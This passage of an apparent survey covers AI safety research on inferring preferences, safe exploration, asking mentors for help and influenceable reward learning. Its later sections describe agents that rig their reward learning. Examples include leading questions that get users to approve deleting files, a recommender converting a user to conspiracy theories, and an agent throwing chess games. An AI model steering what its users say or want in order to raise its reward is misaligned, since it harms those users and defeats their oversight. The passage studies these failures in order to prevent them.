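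Suppose Alice has crossed a room containing a vase ten times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have had an even chance of knocking it over on each crossing. The vase would survive all ten crossings with probability 1/1,024 if Alice didn't care about it, and almost certainly if she did. An intact vase therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about a thousand.

The researchers compared this method with relative reachability, using the inaction baseline, and with a robot that took the written reward literally:

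| Test | Literal robot | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Breakable toy train crossing the room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, but no written reward | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs batteries, not mentioned in the reward | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

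The battery test shows how a penalty can fail. Using up a battery is irreversible, so the robot with the penalty let the train stop. The other robot saw that a battery was gone and the train was still running, and concluded that Alice wanted the train to run. It also concluded that she disliked having batteries, because either preference could have led to the same state. The second conclusion did no harm in the test, but a robot that believed it might throw away the spare batteries in another house.

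In the last test, Alice never had a reason to go near the vase, so it would have survived whether she cared about it or not. The robot therefore learned nothing from finding it intact, and walked straight through it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of her possible paths went past it. The old folder on the user's disk is similar. Keeping it took no effort, so its survival is weak evidence that the user wants it.

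The robot also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it remains unsure of her preferences. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but misjudges what she wants done. For example, if it thought she had picked only two apples in 100 steps, it would infer that she hardly cares about apples.

In a later version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues objected that this method uses the starting state as its baseline, so they would expect it to interfere with changes already under way, as in the sushi restaurant. The toy train is some evidence against this, since the robot let it keep moving because its position did not help explain Alice's behaviour. But that robot had an accurate model of how the train moves by itself. Without one, it could not have told which parts of the scene Alice was responsible for.

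The original experiments also relied on hand-written features and very small environments. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) had the agent learn the features and use learned models to work backwards from the present. Their agent reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. This is a considerable step beyond small grids, but it doesn't test whether an agent avoids side effects such as breaking a vase.

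Some preferences leave no trace in human behaviour. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they did nothing to put it there, so a robot that simulates their past actions would not infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot could tell Alice when the inferred reward conflicts with the one she wrote, and ask her what she wants. If the vase were far from her usual path, the robot would find no conflict and would not ask.

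## Exploring safely when mistakes cannot be undone

Side-effect penalties work only if the agent can predict what its actions will do. An agent that can't yet predict this usually has to explore, trying actions to see what happens. Safe exploration means doing this while avoiding traps, where the loss would be permanent.

### Two kinds of ignorance

An agent may not know what its actions will do, like a rover that can't tell whether its wheels will grip a slope, or it may not know what the person wants, like the agent tidying the user's disk.

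Researchers designed exploration for the first problem. When the rover tries the slope and slides back, it learns something about slopes. When the tidying agent deletes the old folder, it observes only more free space. The user may not notice the loss for a month, and in that time the agent could delete fifty similar folders without any sign of a mistake. Most exploration methods rely on a reward arriving after each action, but an agent that is uncertain about the reward function gets no such signal unless the user provides it.

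Even an agent that knows what counts as a catastrophe learns little from avoiding one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the agent can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home unharmed may conclude that overtaking there is safe.

### Why standard guarantees assume a way back

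Many exploration algorithms favour the states they have visited least. Their guarantees rely on the environment being ergodic, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, so every mistake is temporary. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that researchers present this as a harmless technical condition, although most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. For example, a robot helicopter cannot recover by itself after a crash.

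Other guarantees divide time into episodes. In some, the environment resets after each episode. In others, the agent's score in each episode depends only on how well it does from the state it is already in, so an agent that wrecks its helicopter in the first episode still scores perfectly in later ones, because no agent could do better with a wrecked helicopter. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

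Kosoy uses a small example to show why some assumption is unavoidable. The agent has two actions and knows everything except which of two worlds it is in:

| Action | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | Stay, and keep earning 1 per step | Enter the trap, and earn 0 from then on |
| b | Enter the trap, and earn 0 from then on | Stay, and keep earning 1 per step |

Let x be the probability that the agent's first action is a. The agent enters the trap on that first action with probability 1 − x in World 1 and x in World 2. These add up to 1, so the probability is at least 1/2 in at least one world. Over T steps, an agent that enters the trap at once loses T − 1, because it earns only the reward for its starting state. The agent's expected loss is therefore at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one world, or about 500 when T is 1,000.

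More computing power would not help, because the first observation that distinguishes the worlds comes after the first action. Planning for the worst case would not help either, because both actions have the same worst case. The agent could choose a if it knew that World 1 was much more likely. Kosoy sees two ways for people to supply that knowledge. They can write it down as a formal specification, or they can take part while the agent learns. Much of what people know about avoiding danger is hard to write down, which makes the second option attractive.

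### Staying where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel's method uses a specification. It starts with a probability distribution over how the environment might work and allows the agent to explore only where it can probably get back. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the agent gets from S_T back to its starting state) ≥ δ

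The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. For the helicopter, a δ of 0.98 means it can land safely with at least 98% probability whenever the experiment ends.

Simpler definitions of safety are inadequate. Putting dangerous states off limits isn't enough, because the risk can depend on how often the agent passes through a state. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either, because if only one of two paths leads back and the agent doesn't know which, it may choose the wrong one.

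Planning with the average environment also fails. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average environment, each try succeeds half the time, so an agent that plans with it expects to get through after a few tries, when it actually has a 50% chance of never getting home. An agent that will learn nothing more can safely replace unknown rewards with their averages, but not the unknown effects of its actions.

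Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Their algorithm therefore applies a stricter test that is easier to compute. It uses the average environment but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure where an action leads. The resulting policies are still δ-safe, but the agent may reject some safe options.

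They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but could climb only gentle ones, so a crater was a trap. The researchers measured learning by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the heights of the terrain:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
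| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 98% requirement to the average terrain did just as badly. Among the cautious rovers, the one with the 70% requirement learned nearly five times as much as the one with the 98% requirement, but its designers had to accept up to a 30% chance of losing it.

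A step can be unsafe even if the agent can return from it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a similar test on a smaller patch of Martian terrain. A rover that checked only whether each state was safe quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. One that checked only whether it could return treated every state as reachable. The full method checked both, and the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

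The agent can explore without anyone answering questions, which suits a rover on Mars. Moldovan and Abbeel give a communication delay of 16.6 minutes, during which the rover can travel about 20 metres. But someone has to supply sound beliefs about the terrain beforehand, which in their experiment were based on height measurements from orbit. If the beliefs are wrong, the rover's real chance of getting back may be far below δ.

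The method also deals only with ignorance about what actions do. If a household robot's model records only the robot's position, the robot can break a vase and still return to its starting state by going back to its charging dock. If the model also records the vase, breaking it makes the starting state unreachable, but the designer must have thought to include the vase. The method would also allow an agent to read the user's private letters, because it can close them again and return to its starting state.

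### Judging imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, address ignorance about what the person wants by having the person judge dangerous behaviour that never takes place. Their system, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. It collects examples of how the environment responds to actions and trains a model to predict what each action leads to.
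2. It uses the model to invent sequences of behaviour, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. It trains several neural networks to predict the labels, then returns to step 2 until the predictions settle.
4. It plans with the learned rewards and begins to act.

Ideally, the system would generate the sequence with the highest value of information, but calculating this is impractical in large environments. It therefore generates four kinds of sequence. The first makes the networks disagree, so the user's label should reduce their uncertainty. The second has the highest predicted reward, which exposes cases where the networks wrongly assign high reward to bad behaviour. The third has the lowest predicted reward, because ordinary behaviour may include too few unsafe states to learn from. The fourth is as different as possible from what the user has already seen.

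The invented sequences also have to make sense to the user. The system chooses a sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) is the score for one of the four purposes, and p(τ) is how likely the sequence is under the learned model. If λ is zero, the sequences may be incomprehensible. If λ is too large, they stay too close to ordinary behaviour to reveal anything new.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST correctly classified all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered one after deployment. The methods that Reddy and colleagues compared it with identified none of the unsafe states, and agents trained with those methods failed 75% of the time. ReQueST performed at least twice as well as the alternatives across the experiments, which also included a car-racing game. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show whether real people would recognise the same dangers.

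ReQueST brings back a separate phase for asking about preferences in a setting where learning about rewards would otherwise involve real accidents. The user can object to a car leaving the track before any car has done so. However, collecting the initial examples can still be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues did this by taking random actions in the training environment, which is harmless in a racing game but not on a road. They suggest that safe demonstrations by an expert could replace the random actions. But an agent that has only watched careful driving may predict poorly what happens in a skid, and the user most needs to judge sequences like that.

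The user must be willing to label many sequences and able to recognise danger in them. If the user labels a harmful state as neutral, the networks learn that it is acceptable, and the agent may enter it without asking again. The model must also be able to generate the dangerous states. It can combine familiar things in unusual ways, but it is unlikely to generate lava if its training data contain none.

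### Asking a mentor for the next action

An agent that can still ask questions after it starts work doesn't need to foresee every danger. In Kosoy's design, the agent can hand any single decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches.

This solves the two-world example with one request. The agent assumes that the advisor knows the world and never enters a trap. It lets the advisor make the first decision, sees it choose a, and concludes that it is in World 1. From then on the agent can choose a by itself, without having lost anything.

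The general algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses that each describe how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The agent picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If the advisor would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent hands the decision to the advisor.

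Let γ be the discount factor and H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. Kosoy proved that

- the total loss compared with the best possible policy grows at most like H^(3/4), and
- the number of requests grows like H^(1/4).

When H is 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10 before multiplying by constants. The loss per step shrinks as H grows, which is impossible in the two-world example without help. But the constants can be large. Both bounds contain a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, and this factor is over 30 when N is 10. The bounds also hold only if the true world is one of the hypotheses.

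The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. They only need to never enter a trap and to have some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. The agent can then do better than the advisor. An advisor who sometimes enters traps is much more harmful than an unskilled one, because the agent treats whatever the advisor might do as safe.

### Pessimism about the unprecedented

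A finite list of possible worlds is unrealistic for most tasks. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list and has the agent plan for the worst of the plausible worlds. The agent ranks its world-models by probability, keeps the most probable ones until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief, and chooses the policy whose worst-case value among them is highest. This discourages it from trying anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor decide. It is more likely to do so when it thinks the mentor might earn much more reward than its own cautious plan would.

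Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They also proved a result about any event E that has never happened before. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might:

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model μ. The proof uses a second model that matches μ until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The constant c_E is the agent's initial belief in this second model divided by w(μ). Until E happens, both models fit every observation equally well. If β is high enough, the agent considers both, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

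Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1. With β at 0.9999, the agent avoids causing E with probability at least 90%. With β at 0.999, this lower bound drops to zero. Letting the mentor take all the actions at first would raise the agent's belief in the true model and improve the guarantee.

This result also helps when bad outcomes aren't recognized as bad. Nobody has to tell the agent that deleting a particular folder would be a disaster, or even list it as a possibility, as long as someone could in principle tell from the agent's actions and observations whether it had happened. But the protection covers only the first occurrence, because once the mentor has deleted such a folder, the agent has a precedent for doing the same.

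The agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin and heads earns twice the reward, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. These results are so general that nobody can compute the agent's policy except in very simple cases. They also describe only what happens in the long run, with no bound on how many requests or losses come first.

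### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted an agent that asks its mentor less and less often but causes a catastrophe hardly more often than the mentor does. They score each decision by the probability that it avoids catastrophe and multiply these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only by asking what the mentor would do in the current situation.

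The analysis assumes local generalization, meaning that advice carries over between similar situations. Under this assumption, for situations x and x′, using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them.

Even this isn't enough. Plaut and his co-authors proved that if the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of decisions T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In their proof, the situations lie on a line divided into many short sections, and the agent can't learn anything about the correct action in one section from the others. With a million decisions, 30,000 sections and 1,000 requests, the agent must guess in at least 29,000 sections. If L is 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 120,000, but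 the agent makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. It keeps a weighted set of candidate rules and uses them to propose an action. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If even that one is too different, it asks. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, though it also asks at random now and then to improve its candidates. If n numbers describe each situation, the regret and the number of requests grow at most like

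regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)) requests: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

ignoring constants and logarithms. The total added risk of catastrophe therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and requests become a smaller share of all decisions.

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to total reward in a Markov decision process with traps and no resets. It compares the rewards of an agent and a mentor that start in the same state, so if the agent enters a trap on its first move, the comparison counts the reward it loses at every later step.

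The proof rests on a simple bound. Let R be the expected number of mistakes and ε the distance at which a situation counts as unfamiliar. Each mistake adds a risk of at most Lε, so the total added risk is at most LεR. With L at 0.1, ε at 0.01 and 20 mistakes, it is no more than 2%. An agent that ends up in worse states than the mentor can lose at most the reward for all T steps, so the loss from doing so is at most about T times the added risk. With the right choice of ε, both the loss and the number of requests grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms:

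| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Exponent of T | Bound for a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 201/202 | 930,000 |

With ten numbers, the agent could ask about more than half of its decisions and still stay within the bound. That share would fall to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. The researchers acknowledge that the bounds are only just better than constant supervision when n is large, because the mentor's examples have to cover the whole space of situations. They expect examples supplied at the start to help a great deal, so some early teaching would be useful even for an agent that can ask at any time.

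Of the ask-for-help guarantees, this one deals most directly with an unknown objective. The agent never observes rewards, and the same behaviour meets the bound for every reward function that fits the assumptions. But regret is measured against the mentor's performance. If the mentor carelessly deletes files that the user wants, an agent that does the same has zero regret.

### When the mentor or the warning is missing

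A mentor can more easily say what they would do than judge whether a plan is safe. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor watching for danger may not recognise an unusual sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. A mentor who chooses the next action can stay safe out of habit. This advantage disappears if the agent asks for help only after creating a situation the mentor has never seen. The theorems assume that the mentor has an answer for every state.

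They also assume that the mentor always replies. Suppose the agent faces ten separate decisions like the two-world example, and the mentor misses one request in ten, so the agent has to guess. Each decision then carries a 5% chance of a trap, and the chance of entering at least one is 40%. Waiting for the mentor would avoid this, but an agent can't always wait, for example when it is driving a car and meets something strange on a motorway.

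The agent must also notice when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure the distance between situations perfectly, and they describe reliably detecting unfamiliar situations as a major open problem. In the Lavaland experiments, a classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. An agent that measured distance from those labels would treat the lava as familiar and drive in without asking for help.

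The same researchers suggest that when no mentor is available, an agent might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, much as people take more care with food after food poisoning. But unlike someone with food poisoning, who knows at once that something has gone wrong, an agent that has deleted the wrong folder finds out only if the user tells it.

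## When the agent can influence what it learns about its objective

An agent that depends on the user to tell it what went wrong can affect what the user says. Suppose the tidying agent can choose how to word its question about the old folder. If it asks neutrally, everyone answers truthfully. If it asks "You don't need any of this old stuff, do you?", the users who don't care about the folder still say so, but three in five of those who do care also say they don't.

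With p at 5%, the neutral question is worth 9.5, as before. After the leading question, the agent deletes the files of 98% of users, including 3% who wanted them, so the question is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.03 × 90 = 6.8. But an agent that takes every answer as final counts +10 whenever the user says "I don't care", so it values the leading question at 9.8. It would value wording that got this reply from everyone at 10, while its users would get an average of 5, the same as if it had never asked.

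The main argument against merging the two phases is that the agent can influence what it learns about its objective. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show that an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it during a single run may steer its learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

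Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process ρ by the probability P(R | h, ρ) that it gives each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

Here ξ is the agent's starting belief about which environment it is in. The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the policy can affect both what happens and which reward function is used to score it.

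A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so that the history serves purely as evidence about which environment μ the agent is in. There must be a rule η that links environments to reward functions, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over environments.

Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) R be the average reward function after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point h′ in the run, the expected value of this average,

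Σ P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may still affect what it learns in a particular case, but it cannot shift the average. If some policy does shift the average, the process is riggable.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, so the child gets 10 after the answer "banker" and 1 after the answer "doctor". The child follows the same learning rule in every row below, but starts with different beliefs about the parents:

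| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

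If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the family, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If the child knows that they disagree and knows who will say what, the child learns nothing by asking and picks the career by choosing which parent to ask.

The case of independent parents is less obvious. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother makes the child certain that the right career is banking, while asking the father makes the child certain that it is medicine. If the right career were a fact about the family, it would have to be both, which is impossible. The child's choice of parent must therefore partly determine the result, even though neither choice makes "banker" more likely.

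Riggable learning can make an agent choose an action that gives less reward under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the parents disagree, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields only 1. Yet under either reward function, asking the father would have been better by 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never takes such a certain loss. For every riggable process, some reassignment of the rewards would make the agent take one.

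Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the reversal, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But after the reversal, the agent has to lose to get the reward, which is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games against an equal opponent and could lose nearly all of them on purpose, reversing the rule raises its expected reward from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

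The two conditions are closer than this suggests. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. However, the uninfluenceable version may use very odd reward functions. For the child with independent parents, one solution sets the right reward function to something neither parent would recognise as their advice: 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's when both would say "banker", and an even mixture of the two when they would disagree.

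### Asking what someone would have said

A small change to an instruction can remove the agent's influence. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. The learning process is uninfluenceable if someone wrote the function an hour ago, but riggable if someone will write it an hour from now, because the agent can write it itself. A third version tells the agent to maximise the function someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing about its objective by doing so, and the process is again uninfluenceable.

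This method works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy π₀, and the right reward function becomes the one that the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The researchers tested it on a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east, with money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and each move costs 0.1. If the ordinary agent asks neither parent, it gives the two reward functions equal weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy walks straight to the mother, so it treats whatever she would say as correct. The researchers judged both agents by that standard:

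| What the agent knows about the answers | Ordinary agent's best plan | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, either answer equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
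| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but it can't count the money at full value until she has said it, so it loses 0.4 by making a pointless trip. In the second row, it avoids both parents because the money keeps half its value as long as nobody says "doctor".

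The 2.45 in the third row depends partly on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer had counted instead, going to him would have been the right plan. The first two failures don't depend on that choice, because the pointless trip is a waste under both reward functions and the parents in the second row agree.

These agents also had the exact probability of each answer. In a real house, an agent would have to predict what someone would have said if it had behaved differently. Side-effect penalties that use an inaction baseline pose a similar problem. Designers would also have to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid this must settle a great deal in advance. This is awkward for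 an agent whose advantage is being able to leave questions until they come up.

### Can an agent fool itself?

Supporters of assistance have a reply to the career example. An assistance agent treats the person's reward function θ as a fixed, hidden fact. If it updates its beliefs correctly, it cannot expect to push them in any particular direction. For any action a and possible responses o,

Σ P(o | a) P(θ | o, a) = P(θ)

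Each term on the left is the probability that the response is o and the reward function is θ, given the action. Summing these terms over all responses gives the probability of θ given the action, which equals P(θ) because an action cannot change a fact settled before it.

The leading question about the folder shows how this protects the user. Suppose the agent knows that three in five of the users who care will say they don't. It then lowers p only to about 3.1% when a user says "I don't care", as 98% do, and raises p to 100% when a user says "I do care", so the average is still 5%. This agent correctly values the leading question at 6.8, so it asks the neutral one, which is worth 9.5. Encouraging a particular answer only makes the answer less informative. By the same reasoning, an agent that already knows what the mother will say learns nothing by walking over to hear it.

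The weakness of this reply is that the agent needs to know how answers relate to preferences. The result in the example depended entirely on the "three in five" figure, which can't be derived from the rules of probability. If an agent starts with even odds on banking and medicine and then believes whatever a parent says, its learning rule also looks like a prior with an update, but it may be riggable.

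Even an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can behave like one that rigs its learning. Suppose its designers build in the assumption that people know what they want and always say so. The agent then discovers that many users who ask it to keep their files after a neutral question will say they don't care after a leading one. Since it must treat both answers as true, it concludes that these users want to keep the files unless it asks about "this old stuff". Its best plan is then to ask the leading question and delete the files. These users lose files they wanted, even though no part of the agent has deceived another.

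The designers could allow for mistaken answers, but the agent would then have to work out which answer was mistaken. The same behaviour may come from someone who wants the files but gives in to pressure, or from someone who doesn't want them but needs a push to admit it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, cite proofs that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behaviour, so the agent needs something else to tell a bias from a preference.

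The agent may not need a perfect model of people, however. Suppose it is unsure whether the leading question changes what users want or only what they say. The leading question is worth 9.8 if it changes what they want and 6.8 if it changes only what they say. The neutral question is worth 9.5 in both cases, so the agent should ask the leading one only if it is more than 90% sure that the wording changes what people want. Some doubt about whether answers reflect preferences is enough to protect the user here. An agent designed to treat false answers as impossible has no such doubt, and more evidence will not create it.

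### Does asking first remove the incentive?

The child asked a parent before starting a career, and it still went wrong. Putting the questions first therefore doesn't prevent rigging by itself.

Strictly separating asking from acting helps once the elicitation phase is over. The agent's estimate of the objective is then fixed, so nothing it does in the acting phase can replace that estimate with one that is easier to satisfy. An agent that keeps learning while it acts may have an incentive to make that replacement at every step. Even with strict separation, the agent may still have this incentive during the elicitation phase, depending on how the designers evaluate its questions.

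Suppose one module asks about preferences, and another assumes the answers are accurate and acts on them. If the designers train the first module to maximise the reward that the second later reports, it will learn to ask the leading question, which scores 9.8, rather than the neutral one, which scores 9.5. It will learn this even though it never touches a file. A salesperson on commission who fills in a questionnaire about the customer's needs has a similar incentive, even if someone else delivers the goods.

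Boutilier's system also values a question by the decisions that follow, but it assumes a fixed utility function and known error rates, so an answer can raise expected utility only by leading to a better decision. This safeguard weakens if the error rates are wrong, for example because the system ignores how a question's wording affects the answer.

Designers could instead judge the first module by how accurate its estimates are, if they have an independent way to check them. Judging it by how confident the estimates are would be risky, because a module that treats every reply as accurate could become very confident by wording its questions so that they always get the same reply.

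All of this assumes that there is a fixed preference for the questions to uncover. A question can also change what the person wants.

### Preferences that change along the way

Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to cover people whose preferences change. Their model adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions can change both the world and θ. Their central example is a recommender system that may show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, with these rewards for each step:

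| | Original Bob | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Agent does nothing | +10 | −100 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, doing nothing for ten steps earns 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 on the first step, while he still objects, and +100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Under this scoring, the agent should therefore convert him, although the same ten steps would score −1,000 by his original preferences.

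Asking first seems to solve this. The agent learns Bob's reward function at the start and uses it throughout:

maximise Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

where θ₀ is his initial state of mind. Carroll and colleagues note that this is one way to interpret reward learning. In Bob's case it works well, as long as the agent asks him before he has become a conspiracy theorist. If it asks afterwards, it learns that he wants more conspiracy theories. If he later drifts back to his old self and objects, the agent shows him more until he stops objecting. The researchers call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every month may not help, because each time the agent may find a man who says he wants things to stay as they are.

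They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences while he still approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may then encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

An agent can also change the preferences it set out to satisfy. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an agent that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10. The agent keeps him there anyway, because he would have approved before he became a poet.

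The problems in Bob's and Derek's cases arise even if the questions themselves are harmless. If questions can do harm, asking first gives even less protection. Suppose one suggestive question is enough to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The agent then learns his new reward function, under which it can earn 1,000 in ten steps, compared with 100 under the old one. If the agent's designers judge its questions by later reward, it has a strong reason to ask that one. Judging them by the accuracy of its estimate would remove that reason but give it no reason to avoid the question, since it would estimate Bob's new reward function perfectly.

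### Which version of the person counts?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences the agent should serve. The table gives the best policy under each, with Bob starting in his original state:

| Preferences that score each step | What the agent does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, and stops at the last step |
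| The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| The person's at that moment, but the agent must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| The person's at that moment, and the agent looks only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
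| Those of one version that the designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Those of every version, all of which must find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The two rules that reliably leave both men alone do so by being very cautious. Carroll and colleagues' example of a fitness app shows the drawback. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want the app to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad the app nudged her and wants more nudges. Many people would say the app should nudge her at least once, but both rules forbid it.

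Diana's rewards are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. A rule based only on the rewards must therefore treat the two cases alike, so someone has to judge which kind of influence is acceptable. If Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he might realistically score it far below −100, but that would not remove the need for judgment, because the converted Bob could raise his own score in response, and both could keep making their scores more extreme indefinitely.

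Supporters of assistance could also treat Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world and give him one fixed reward function that covers both versions of him. The objective would then be a fixed fact again. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has decided how to weigh the versions, but the proof doesn't provide a way to decide. The obvious choice, letting the current version score each step, can lead the agent to do something that no version wants. Suppose the original person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the influenced person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer to be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50, but influencing them nine times and leaving them alone at the last step earns 185, because the influenced person scores both actions higher.

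Designers also can't rely on limiting how far ahead the agent plans. Over two steps, converting Bob earns 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, so an agent that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to convert him. Over three steps, converting him earns 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. But a shorter horizon can make other kinds of influence more attractive. Clickbait gets attention immediately but loses the user's trust later, so an agent that ignores the future has more reason to use it.

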